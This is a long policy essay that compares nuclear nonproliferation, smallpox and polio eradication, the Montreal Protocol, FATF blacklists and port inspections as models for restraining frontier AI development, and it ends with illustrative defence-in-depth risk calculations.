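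Sanctions have worked better on governments that had not yet built a weapon and could expect relief, though promising relief helps only if the government expects it to last. Sanctions were one of the pressures that led Libya to give up its programme, and they helped bring Iran to the 2015 agreement that limited its enrichment. The United States left that agreement in 2018, and Iran then gradually abandoned the limits and increased its stock of highly enriched uranium (Profile, *Парламент Ирана готов срочно оформить выход страны из Договора о нераспространении*, in Russian).

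Security guarantees address the fear that makes governments want a bomb. The United States promised to defend Japan, West Germany and South Korea, with nuclear weapons if necessary. South Korea began a secret nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s, when it doubted that American troops would stay. The United States threatened to reconsider the alliance if the programme continued. South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975 and later abandoned the programme.

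Ukraine received a much weaker promise. It agreed to give up the Soviet warheads it had inherited, and it joined the NPT in December 1994. The United States, Britain and Russia gave it "assurances" that they would respect its borders, but did not promise to fight for it. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. Ukraine never had full control of the warheads, so they might not have protected it. But a government considering whether to give up nuclear weapons now has reason to distrust such assurances.

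### Strikes on nuclear sites

Governments have also used force. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and an unfinished Syrian one in 2007. The United States and Israel bombed Iranian sites in June 2025, and nuclear facilities came under attack again in the war that began on 28 February 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

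Syria does not seem to have rebuilt its reactor. In Iraq, many historians think the attack persuaded Saddam Hussein to begin a larger and better-hidden programme, which inspectors uncovered only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The 2025 strikes on Iran destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. But Murphy reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) that Iran has not disclosed what happened to its highly enriched uranium. Before the strikes, Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 percent. By the IAEA's measure, that would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

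States have used force against Iraq, Syria and Iran, all NPT members that were suspected of cheating and did not yet have a bomb. Four states outside the treaty, North Korea, India, Pakistan and Israel, have working weapons, and nobody has attacked them to take their arsenals away. This fits the earlier argument that sabotaging AI projects is more likely to delay a rival's programme than to end it.

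### A test ban that is not in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids all nuclear explosions. It has 179 parties, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026), but it takes effect only after 44 named states have ratified it, and nine of those ratifications are missing. North Korea, India and Pakistan never signed the treaty. Egypt, Israel, Iran, China and the United States signed it but stopped short of ratification, and Russia withdrew its own ratification in 2023.

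The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot take effect until 44 listed states have ratified it. Any one of them can therefore block it, as with any agreement that needs unanimous consent. Yet testing has almost stopped. States conducted more than 2,000 tests between 1945 and 1996, about 40 a year, but fewer than 12 in the thirty years since. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea conducted six tests between 2006 and 2017.

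The largest nuclear powers gave up fairly little by not testing. They had plenty of data from earlier tests and could use computer simulations to maintain their weapons, while a ban made it harder for newcomers to catch up. They also expected that any test would be detected. AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026) quotes Robert Floyd, who leads the organization that monitors testing, as saying that any state that tested a new weapon would be found out.

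Very small explosions are harder to detect. In February 2026 American officials accused China of a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020, and said the United States would resume testing on an "equal basis" with China and Russia. China called the accusation "outright lies". Floyd said his organization had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test, but its network can identify only explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, as Tandon reports in *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests* (2026). That threshold is about one-thirtieth the size of the Hiroshima bomb. The Deep Cuts Commission's *Preserving the moratorium on explosive nuclear weapons tests* adds that the network recorded two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, on the day of the alleged test.

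Public evidence does not show whether China broke the ban, but the dispute could end the restraint either way. Russia says it will test only if the United States does so first. At the end of August the UN was still warning governments not to resume testing. An informal ban can last for decades as long as its most powerful participants believe the others are observing it, but it is in danger once they stop believing this.

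### The treaty in 2026

NPT members review the treaty at a conference roughly every five years. The latest one ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed statement, the third failure in a row. The United States insisted on a sentence that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused and wanted the conference to condemn the attacks on its facilities, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). Do Hung Viet, the Vietnamese diplomat who presided, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime".

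That may be too gloomy. Goodman notes in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (2026) that all three conferences broke down over a single regional issue, and argues that review conferences should not focus on such disputes. The treaty still binds its members without a closing statement. But members without nuclear weapons have reason to think that the disarmament half of the bargain is failing, since New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026.

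Iran is a more immediate problem. On 12 June 2025 it told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, the day the bombing began. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Iran has kept inspectors out of all the sites bombed in 2025. In the most recent quarter, inspectors visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr.

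The IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement in June 2025 but waited until September 2026 to refer it to the Security Council. In *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (UK government, 2026), France, Germany, Britain and the United States described the delay as patience. The delay also shows how slowly the nonproliferation regime can respond to a member that has already produced material close to weapons grade.

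Iran remains in the NPT for now. Its foreign ministry said in November that it had not decided to leave, while a senior member of parliament said parliament could quickly pass a withdrawal law if the leadership wanted one. In September, 130 lawmakers called for withdrawal and argued that "maximum supervision" had brought Iran no security and helped its enemies choose targets, according to Tehran Times' *130 Iranian lawmakers call for legal process to withdraw from NPT*.

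Their complaint leaves out Iran's own violations, but the incentive they describe is real. North Korea left the treaty, built weapons and has not been attacked, while Iran stayed in and was bombed twice. Other governments might conclude that a state is safer once it has left and finished its weapon than it is as a member under suspicion. If Iran left, it would be only the second member to do so.

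### Was it the treaty, alliances or luck?

Hanson (2026), in *The 2026 Review Conference on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, judges the NPT "remarkably successful". Few states have nuclear weapons, which is consistent with that judgment but does not show that the treaty was responsible. Most countries never tried to build a bomb, and many that could have done so were under American protection.

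Alliances cannot explain every decision to forgo nuclear weapons. Sweden and Switzerland were neutral, and both had studied nuclear weapons before they gave up the idea and joined the NPT, though Sweden may have counted on American help in a war. Neither Argentina nor Brazil relied on a nuclear protector against the other. They agreed in 1991 to inspect each other's facilities, several years before either joined the NPT, so their restraint owed much to an agreement between neighbours.

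The effects of alliances and the treaty are also hard to separate, because governments used one to strengthen the other. American pressure pushed South Korea into the NPT, and the treaty then gave inspectors a right to check that it kept its promise not to build nuclear weapons. Similar inspections in Iraq before 1991 missed a large secret programme because they covered only the sites Iraq had declared. The IAEA obtained broader powers in 1997, but only in countries that agreed to them. The treaty probably made restraint easier for governments that already had other reasons for it, and did much less to stop the few that were determined to build a bomb.

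Luck matters more in explaining why no nuclear war has happened. The American monopoly ended 77 years ago, with the Soviet Union's first test in 1949. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 percent in each of those years, the chance of avoiding one would have been 0.99⁷⁷, or about 46 percent. The world could therefore have avoided nuclear war even if the risk was one that nobody should accept, so surviving these holdouts so far does not show that it can live safely with holdouts.

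### Which conditions hold for AI

Nonproliferation could tolerate holdouts partly because one more arsenal is not itself a catastrophe. A nuclear weapon does nothing until someone decides to use it, and other governments have years to influence that decision. The same is true of a dangerous AI model that a government keeps secure and under control. But if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, building a superintelligence that nobody can control would cause a catastrophe even if it happened only once.

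Fissile material is also scarce, and it stays scarce because the second bomb needs as much of it as the first. Chips are similarly scarce for developers that want to train a frontier model, which is why chip controls resemble the work of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. But the computation needed for a given capability falls every year, and a trained model costs almost nothing to copy. The electronic weapon designs in the Khan network were dangerous, but a buyer still needed uranium and centrifuges. Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets the finished product and needs only the hardware to run it.

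India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea can be deterred because each has a government that wants to survive and territory that others could attack. A state with a frontier AI project can be deterred for the same reasons. Deterrence works much less well on a company that believes its system is safe, and it doesn't work at all on a small group that wants mass death.

Time may be the largest difference between nuclear nonproliferation and AI. Nuclear suppliers took eighteen years after India's test to require full safeguards, and the Khan network sold nuclear technology for sixteen years before anyone stopped it. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four to seven months. A regime that took as long to correct its failures as nonproliferation did would be far too slow for AI, unless developers stopped publishing their most dangerous models.

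The NPT is also a poor model for restraining the countries that matter most. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated it together during the Cold War, which gives some hope that Washington and Beijing could cooperate too, but they agreed mainly on limits for other countries. A similar AI treaty would bind countries that host no frontier developer and leave American and Chinese companies free to keep developing frontier AI. It could slow the emergence of new developers, but it would not make the existing ones more careful.

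The bargain might work better for AI in one way, because suppliers would keep more control than they had over reactors. To share the benefits of nuclear energy, Canada had to send India a reactor, and it could not take the plutonium back. A company can let people in another country use an AI model over the internet without giving them its weights, and can cut off access if they misuse it. Users might still distil the model, and their governments might resent depending on a foreign company, but countries would still gain something valuable in return for giving up the development of frontier models.

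Resolution 1540 offers a more promising precedent for preventing the spread of dangerous models. The Security Council could require every state to make it a crime to publish or sell models with a few specified capabilities, such as giving detailed help with making a pandemic pathogen. Its fifteen members could bind the other 178 UN members without their individual consent, but only if neither the United States nor China used its veto. Governments would also have to enforce the rule before a model was published.

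## How other regimes dealt with non-members

The Security Council can order every state to pass a law, but it cannot give a government the staff or the will to enforce it. The international bodies that fight disease, ozone loss, money laundering and unsafe shipping have all dealt with governments that could not or would not do their part. They have paid for the work in those states, refused to trade with them, or checked what arrived from them.

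### Paying to end smallpox

Disease eradication is one of the purest weakest-link goods. As long as smallpox circulated in even one country, travellers could carry it to any other, so every country had to keep vaccinating.

Ruhr University Bochum's *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (2021) summarizes a model of this problem by Scott Barrett. A country that vaccinates enough people eliminates the disease at home, but gets the full reward only if every other country does the same. Suppose a country's payoff is 10 if it vaccinates only as much as suits it, 6 if it alone eliminates the disease, and 15 if every country does and vaccination can stop. Each country then wants to eliminate the disease if it expects all the others to. But suppose one of ten countries is so poor that universal elimination would leave it with 7 instead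 of 10. It would rather not take part, and each of the other nine then loses 5, or 45 in total. They can pay it the 3 it would lose by taking part and still gain 42.

When the World Health Organization began its intensified campaign in 1967, smallpox was infecting perhaps 10 to 15 million people a year, almost all in poor countries. The United States had eliminated the disease at home but was still spending about $150 million a year to keep it out. The campaign cost about $300 million over more than a decade, and roughly a third of that came from international donors. The Soviet Union donated much of the vaccine during the Cold War, even though an American led the campaign.

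The smallpox campaign also found a way to work where health services were weak. In Nigeria in late 1966, the American doctor William Foege did not have enough vaccine for everyone, so his team looked for cases and vaccinated the people around them. This worked because smallpox has no animal host and nearly everyone who caught it developed a visible rash. Local health workers and foreign advisers used the method across South Asia and the Horn of Africa. The last naturally occurring case was in Somalia in October 1977.

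The last person to die of smallpox was a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, who caught it in 1978, probably from a laboratory in the building where she worked. Once the disease was gone, the remaining danger came from the few countries advanced enough to keep the virus for research.

### Why polio persists

Governments agreed in 1988 to eradicate polio by 2000, and they have since come very close. Pakistan had an estimated 20,000 cases a year in the early 1990s and 31 in 2025, according to Arab News' *Pakistan reports ninth polio case of 2026 as vaccination drive continues* (2026). But wild poliovirus is still endemic in Pakistan and Afghanistan.

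| Confirmed wild polio cases | Afghanistan | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 25 | 74 |
| 2025 | 21 | 31 |
| 2026 so far | 42 (to 25 October) | 12 (to early December) |

The Afghan figures and Pakistan's earlier ones are WHO counts reported in ABC Color's *Los talibanes vacunan a 12,8 millones de niños contra la polio* (2026). Pakistan's latest count comes from BolNews' *New Polio Case Confirmed in Bannu* (2026).

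Only about one infection in 200 causes paralysis, so Afghanistan's 42 cases suggest more than 8,000 infections, most of them in people who never knew they had the virus. Health workers therefore have to vaccinate nearly every young child repeatedly, rather than look for cases and vaccinate around them as Foege did.

As insurgents, the Taliban restricted polio vaccination in Afghanistan and sometimes banned it. In power they have allowed national campaigns, including a recent one that aimed to reach 12.8 million children, but they have not allowed house-to-house vaccination, the most effective method, since October 2024. WHO considers this an obstacle to reaching every child in the areas of highest risk. Afghan officials instead blame new cases on the mass return of refugees from Pakistan, according to Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026). Both explanations may be partly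 right, since the virus crosses the border and spreads where too few children are immune.

Pakistan's government wants to end polio and sends more than 200,000 health workers door to door, but it doesn't fully control the places where the virus survives. IANS's *Pakistan reports 11th polio case in 2026 from Khyber Pakhtunkhwa* (2026) describes three attacks during November's campaign. Gunmen kidnapped four polio workers on 2 November, killed two police officers who were on their way to guard a vaccination team on 3 November, and kidnapped a supervisor on 4 November. Some parents also refuse the vaccine.

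Incomplete vaccination can even cause new outbreaks. The oral vaccine contains a weakened live virus, which can spread among unvaccinated people and eventually regain the ability to paralyse. The Democratic Republic of the Congo had 64 cases from one such strain by 7 October 2026, compared with seven in all of 2025, according to the Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Polio This Week* (2026). WHO's director-general reported funding gaps (Bukhari, 2026, *Wild Poliovirus Transmission Persists in Afghanistan and Pakistan*). Donors may find it hard to keep funding work on the last few dozen cases, although stopping early could waste much of what they have already spent.

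Money and expertise can strengthen a weak link if the people in charge let outsiders work there. Richer countries could lend inspectors to a government that wants to supervise an AI company but has no qualified inspectors of its own. A government that wants the company to go ahead is more likely to refuse such help, as the Taliban did in the years when they banned vaccinators.

### The Montreal Protocol's trade ban

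Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. They destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited CFC production. It also banned members from trading CFCs, and some products containing them, with non-members.

The Montreal Protocol banned trade in CFCs with non-members. Without the ban, factories could have moved to countries outside the treaty and sold CFCs back to its members, which is the kind of leakage that worried Ostrom in climate policy. The ban also made staying out of the treaty costly, and the cost rose with every country that joined.

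Barrett's model of the ban shows why numbers matter. Suppose there are N identical countries, obeying the treaty costs each of them c after counting its own benefit from a healthier ozone layer, and losing trade with any one country costs g. If z other countries have joined, a country that stays out loses trade with those z. If it joins, it loses trade with the N − 1 − z still outside and also pays c. It should join if

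gz > g(N − 1 − z) + c,

which means that z must be greater than (N − 1 + c/g)/2.

With ten countries, c at 3 and g at 1, this tipping point is six. A country should stay out if five others have joined, but it should join if seven have. The treaty can therefore have two stable outcomes, one with no members and one with all ten countries. If c is above 9, a country always does better by staying out than by obeying, even when all nine others have joined.

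Negotiators can get countries past the tipping point by having a treaty take effect only once enough of them have ratified it. The Montreal Protocol required ratification by at least eleven countries that together accounted for two-thirds of world CFC consumption. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, cite work by Wagner showing that the protocol's trade restriction led some countries to join because others had.

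The treaty succeeded partly because of the threat and partly because chemical companies had developed substitutes, which kept c low. China and India stayed out at first, then joined in 1991 and 1992, after richer countries agreed to set up a fund to pay poorer countries' costs. Eventually every member of the United Nations joined. Payment and exclusion together probably achieved more than either would have alone.

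### Why trade threats often fail

Trade is easier to use as a punishment than a global public good, because a government can stop trading with one offender but can't deny that offender the benefit of an intact ozone layer. This makes trade penalties an attractive way to enforce other goals. The economist William Nordhaus proposed a "climate club" whose members would tax carbon and put a tariff on imports from non-members. Barrett and Dannenberg object that his plan depends on non-members promising not to retaliate, and that non-members would have no reason to keep such a promise.

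In one model of trade penalties, a country weighs what it gains by shirking against what it gains from trade. If shirking is worth enough, no tariff will make any country join. In other cases, the threat of penalties works only once enough countries have joined, as with CFCs. Retaliation makes outright failure more likely, because it hurts the countries imposing the penalty. Even where full membership would be best for everyone, a country unsure what the others will do may find it safer to stay out.

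Barrett and Dannenberg ran a laboratory experiment in which groups voted on whether to link trade to a public good. Under one rule, a single vote for linkage made everyone play the linked game. Under the other, linkage needed a majority big enough to pass the tipping point. Groups attempted linkage more often under the first rule but succeeded more often under the second. Overall, they did better under the majority rule, especially when the gains from trade were small compared with those from the public good.

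The United States largely sets its chip export controls alone, and other suppliers have to comply. China has promised countermeasures. A group of chip-producing states that first agreed on a common safety condition would be harder to assemble, but its threat to withhold chips would be more believable.

### CFC-11 from eastern China

A trade ban cannot stop cheating inside a member state. Countries had reported producing almost no CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, since the late 2000s, and the protocol banned it worldwide from 2010. In May 2018, scientists led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that the concentration of CFC-11 in the atmosphere was falling much more slowly than expected. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, after 2012.

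A year later another group used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan, downwind of the factories, to trace roughly half of the global increase to eastern China, chiefly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Emissions from the area had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year. The rest of the increase may have come from places where no station was close enough to detect it. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaigning organization, had meanwhile found Chinese foam companies that openly admitted to using CFC-11, mainly because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

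China inspected factories and prosecuted offenders. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, and emissions from eastern China returned to roughly their earlier level. The cheating went on for about five years before anyone exposed it, then largely stopped within two years. It delayed the ozone layer's recovery only slightly.

The wind carried the gas to monitors outside China, so they could detect it without China's permission. AI training releases nothing comparable, and finding a data centre does not show what its chips are doing. Stopping the foam companies also required the Chinese government to be willing to act against them once foreign scientists had embarrassed it.

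### Financial blacklists

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989, sets rules against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. Its assessors check whether a country has adopted FATF's 40 recommendations and enforces them. FATF puts countries with serious weaknesses on a "grey" list, and the worst on a "black" list. Banks elsewhere then look more closely at customers from those countries or refuse their business, even if the countries are not FATF members.

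Being listed by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) seems to hurt a country's economy. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduced a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP. Trager, Harack and colleagues report in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023) that the share of countries complying with FATF's recommendations rose from 36 percent in 2012 to 76 percent in 2022. They caution that trends in money laundering, and so FATF's effect on it, are hard to measure. Governments may have passed the recommended laws without catching many more criminals.

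An experiment by the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman supports that doubt. Posing as customers, they emailed more than 3,700 firms around the world, asking them to set up companies that would hide their owners. FATF's rules require such firms to identify the customer. Nearly half of the replies did not ask for proper identification. Firms in well-known tax havens obeyed the rule more often than firms in the United States, a founding member of FATF. The havens had faced years of pressure, while nobody could blacklist the United States.

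The lists are also weak against countries that are already isolated. FATF has called for measures against North Korea for more than a decade, but this has had little effect because the country has few legitimate banking links left to lose.

### Inspecting ships in port

A ship has to obey the laws of the country whose flag it flies, and some countries sell the use of their flags to owners who want little supervision. Port inspections limit the damage, because a port's government can inspect any foreign ship that enters and detain it until the owner repairs it. Trager and colleagues explain that the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, audits countries but cannot punish them. Port authorities punish them instead, by delaying or refusing their ships.

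European maritime authorities have coordinated port inspections since 1982 under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, which Canada joined in 1994. They rank flags by their ships' records and inspect ships under the worst flags more often. The share of inspected ships that they detained fell from almost one in ten in 2000 to about one in thirty in 2010. Some of that improvement may have come from owners sending their worst ships elsewhere.

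Countries can also spread a standard by restricting access to their ports. Barrett and Dannenberg note that coastal states had a reason to turn away tankers that did not meet a new international design standard for preventing oil spills. A tanker is worth more if it can enter more ports, so each port that enforced the standard gave shipowners everywhere another reason to adopt it.

Aviation regulators use the same method. The United States can bar a country's airlines if the country's safety supervision falls below international standards, and China and the European Union have related rules. The world had 41 civil aviation accidents in 1944 and 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. Better aircraft must explain much of the decline, but airlines that need access to foreign airports also press their own governments to regulate well.

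Ships that never enter a well-run port escape inspection. Hundreds of old tankers now carry sanctioned Russian and Iranian oil. They change flags or fly false ones, switch off their tracking signals and transfer cargo at sea. They still sail past countries that would never admit them, and a spill from one of them could reach those countries' coasts.

### Certifying countries for AI

Trager and colleagues propose applying these methods to civilian AI. An International AI Organization would certify countries, not companies, after checking that they had adopted minimum safety rules and could enforce them. Certified countries would refuse to import products whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to export chips and other inputs to uncertified countries.

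One possible standard would require a certified country to license models trained with more than about 10²⁴ operations, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. MIRI's draft treaty would ban training above the same compute threshold, whereas certification would let a company train such a model if its own regulator approved.

National regulators would inspect their own companies, so foreign inspectors would not learn a leading developer's secrets. The international body would inspect companies itself only when their government asked. These inspections would help small states that want to regulate AI but can't afford the experts, much as WHO's advisers helped countries with few doctors.

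Governments often fail to punish treaty violations because each would rather leave the burden to others. Under the stronger version of the proposal, a country would have to write the trade restrictions into its own law before it could get a certificate. Punishment would then be automatic, and a government that wanted to be lenient would have to change its law and risk its own certificate. The drawback is that if one important market left, others could follow.

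In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest starting certification with a few major players and using access to their markets to attract the rest. The first step need not take decades. In 1944, it took 52 governments about a month to negotiate the convention that created the international aviation agency, although they had a common interest in safe flights and today's AI powers may lack a comparable one.

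### Which holdouts a certificate would move

The plan would work best on the tenth jurisdiction in the original example if its company wanted to sell abroad. If nine certified countries refused its products and withheld chips, a small state would lose far more trade than it could gain from one reckless company. Experience with the Montreal Protocol suggests that most such states would join, particularly if someone also paid their costs.

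The United States and China are different, because both have huge home markets and other countries depend on their AI. If the United States stayed out, the members would have to give up American models and perhaps American chips, and many would probably leave the agreement instead. Trager and colleagues recognize that the great powers' interests diverge more over AI than they did over civil aviation. In Barrett's model, c may also be enormous. A government that expects advanced AI to bring lasting military superiority will not give it up to protect its exports. The plan excludes military AI, so a government could move a dangerous project into its defence ministry and keep its certificate.

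Customs officers would have trouble applying the import ban. They can test a refrigerator for CFCs, but a car looks the same whether or not an uncertified AI system helped to design it. The Montreal Protocol's parties faced a similar problem with goods made using CFCs but not containing them, such as some electronics. They considered banning these goods too, but decided in 1993 that a ban was impractical. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods and say that export controls would have to evolve.

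The ban might also face a challenge at the World Trade Organization, which considers how much a restriction contributes to its goal and whether a milder one would do. Trager and colleagues think the ban would probably survive if it reduced the risk. But the worst dangers from AI do not depend on trade. A published model or an engineered pathogen would cross borders without an importer, so, as with the sanctioned tankers, refusing entry would not keep out the harm.

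Certification would also need realistic tests. Findley and his colleagues learned more about company-formation firms by posing as customers than they could have by reading the law. An AI certifier could similarly have people try to rent computing power for an unlicensed training run. It would have to do this in the United States as well as in small states that can be offended at little political risk.

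An AI regime may have more trouble acting in time than finding willing inspectors. WHO could return to a district where smallpox had reappeared, and the ozone layer survived years of illegal CFC-11. A bank that launders money or a ship that sinks does limited damage, so regulators can correct their rules afterwards. FATF assesses each country only once every several years, which is slow but tolerable for money laundering. Open-weight models are only months behind the frontier, so a certifier on FATF's timetable might discover that a national regulator had stopped doing its job only after several dangerous models had spread. The certifier would probably need staff working permanently alongside the regulators it certified.

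## Whether several partial protections add up to enough

The protections proposed in reply to the weakest-link objection might achieve more together than separately, as payments and trade bans did in the Montreal Protocol. No single protection stops every attempt, but an attempt that gets past one may be stopped by another.

Engineers call the use of several partial protections defence in depth. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) finds versions of it in nuclear reactors, aviation and chemical plants, where failures are very damaging and nobody can foresee every threat. But *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that people who recommend layers of protection rarely calculate what a layer is worth.

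Restraint among developers is close to a weakest-link good, since one developer's failure can harm everyone. Layers of protection help because only one layer has to stop any particular attempt to cause harm, which makes protection against that attempt a best-shot good.

### Three layers in an ordinary year

The round numbers in this example are only illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose twenty actors could cause a catastrophe, and each has a 2 percent chance per year of an attempt (including an accident) that would succeed in an undefended world. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in that world is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 percent a year.

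Adding three protections lowers the risk in this example. Chip controls cut the number of capable actors from twenty to five. Deterrence halves each actor's annual chance of making an attempt, to 1 percent. Defences stop 80 percent of attempts, which leaves each actor with a 0.2 percent annual chance of success. The annual risk falls to 1 − 0.998⁵, or about 1 percent, and the risk over a decade is about 10 percent.

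| What fails | Annual risk |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0% |
| Deterrence only | 2.0% |
| Chip controls only | 3.9% |
| Defences only | 4.9% |
| All three | 33.2% |

Losing any one layer leaves most of the protection in place. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg use a similar calculation in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, multiplying the chance that a catastrophe starts by the chance that it then becomes global and the chance that it then kills everyone. Halving any of the three halves the risk of extinction, so they recommend asking which is easiest to halve. The cheapest improvements to each layer soon run out, so a large budget should usually cover all three.

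### When the layers fail together

Multiplying the layers' failure rates is valid only if the layers fail independently. Suppose instead that each year has a one-in-ten chance of being a bad year in which all three fail. The annual risk is then

0.9 × 1.0% + 0.1 × 33.2% = 4.2%,

and the risk over a decade is 35 percent. Nearly four-fifths of the danger now comes from the bad years, so strengthening a layer that works only in ordinary years achieves little. Raising the share of attempts that defences stop from 80 to 90 percent lowers the ten-year risk only to 32 percent. Making bad years half as common lowers it to 23 percent.

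A sudden jump in AI capability could weaken several protections at once. If a new training method made dangerous models much cheaper to build, many more actors could build them despite existing limits on chips. Governments would not yet have decided which uses of the method to punish, and defenders would not have prepared for what the models could do. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, found a similar problem among seven techniques for making AI systems safe. They judged that extreme or sudden progress could defeat at least four of the seven, and that the techniques easiest to adopt shared almost all their weaknesses. Their analysis is exploratory and does not cover government policy, but it gives some reason to doubt that different-looking protections fail independently.

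A crisis between great powers could do the same. Chip suppliers might stop enforcing controls together, and governments already at war would have little left to threaten each other with. Health agencies might stop sharing data on outbreaks. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues warn that even a regional war can weaken many defences by disrupting cooperation. They cite the deadliest accident in aviation history, a collision between two planes on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted planes to this one, which became so crowded that planes had to taxi on the runway.

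The best protection against a bad year is one that does not depend on the others. If defences keep working when chip controls and deterrence fail, the ten-year risk is 15 percent instead of 35. Air filters already installed, for example, would still work during a diplomatic crisis.

### When cutting the number of attackers barely helps

The model assumes few actors, most of whom attempt nothing in a given year. The same layers work much less well against many determined attackers. This follows from Bostrom's argument that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to cause a disaster.

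In the earlier example, 8,000 people want to destroy civilization. The number who must get through to do so is equally likely to fall within any doubling up to 8,000, such as 100 to 200 or 4,000 to 8,000. The three layers together stop all but one attempt in forty, so about 200 attackers get through. That is enough for disaster in 59 percent of cases, so the layers remove only 41 percent of the risk, compared with 97 percent when there were twenty actors. Halving the risk from the 8,000 would require stopping all but about 90 of them.

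This argument applies when many people have the means of destruction, threats do not deter them, and the damage each could do is very uncertain. Bostrom accepts that it does not apply when only a few states are involved, since it can then matter a great deal if one government changes its mind. It also does not apply to a new technology that still needs specialized equipment. If only biologists in a certain kind of laboratory could use the technology, screening them would reduce the risk for perhaps several years.

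Training a frontier model is still closer to the case of a few actors, but an open-weight model that made mass murder easy would be closer to the case of 8,000 actors. Such a model might arrive only months after the first closed model with the same ability. The biology trial, in which novices struggled with laboratory work even with AI's help, suggests that a shortage of practical skill might keep the number of capable people low for longer.

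### Where the replies work against one another

Strengthening one layer can also weaken another. Defenders in every country need capable AI and chips to run it, but supplying them also gives more people the means to attack. Suppose that distributing AI widely lets defences stop 90 percent of attempts instead of 80, but doubles the number of capable actors from five to ten. The annual risk stays at 1 percent. If the number of actors triples to fifteen instead, the risk rises to 1.5 percent. Companies can reduce this conflict by giving vetted defenders access over the internet without releasing the weights, as Anthropic does.

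Threats of sabotage make cooperation harder. A government that expects an attack on its data centres has reason to hide them from inspectors, who might reveal targets. Iranian lawmakers made this complaint about nuclear inspections. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes the same difficulty in the nuclear test-ban talks of early 1963, when Moscow offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Inspections could help tell an underground test from an earthquake, but they could also be used to spy. The treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

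Daley thinks AI could make this conflict worse. Better analysis helps inspectors detect cheating, but it also lets them infer more secrets from the same data, so the inspected government may share less data. He recommends monitoring systems that reveal whether a government has complied and as little else as possible. Nobody has shown that such systems would work against a determined state.

Secrecy can also slow defenders. In Bostrom's story of an easily made atomic bomb, the physicist Leo Szilard cannot persuade colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them spreads the dangerous idea. An AI company that discovers a dangerous capability faces a similar choice. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* calls for companies to publish more about their models, as OpenAI did with GPT-3 in 2020, so that outside experts can contribute to security research. But publishing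 its training methods in detail would also help a company's rivals catch up. Defenders mostly need to know what a model can do, which is safer to share than how to build it.

### A universal regime with imperfect detection

The same test applies to a universal regime. If its rules reach all twenty actors and it stops 95 percent of attempts, the annual risk is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or 2 percent, and the ten-year risk is 18 percent. To match three layers that fail independently, it would have to stop 97.5 percent of attempts.

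Like the layers, a universal regime can fail as a whole, for example if a major power withdraws. In the table, a collapse of either arrangement is assumed to return that year's risk to the original 33 percent, unless defences survive it.

| Arrangement | Ten-year risk without collapse | Ten-year risk if it collapses one year in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Three layers | 10% | 35% |
| Three layers, with defences that survive the collapse | 10% | 15% |
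| Universal regime that stops 95% | 18% | 41% |
| Universal regime that stops 99% | 4% | 31% |
| Universal regime that stops 95%, with defences that survive the collapse | 4% | 11% |

The last row is the safest if collapses happen. Supporters of universal coverage therefore have good reason to invest in defences, and people who prefer defences have less reason to oppose universal rules on safety grounds.

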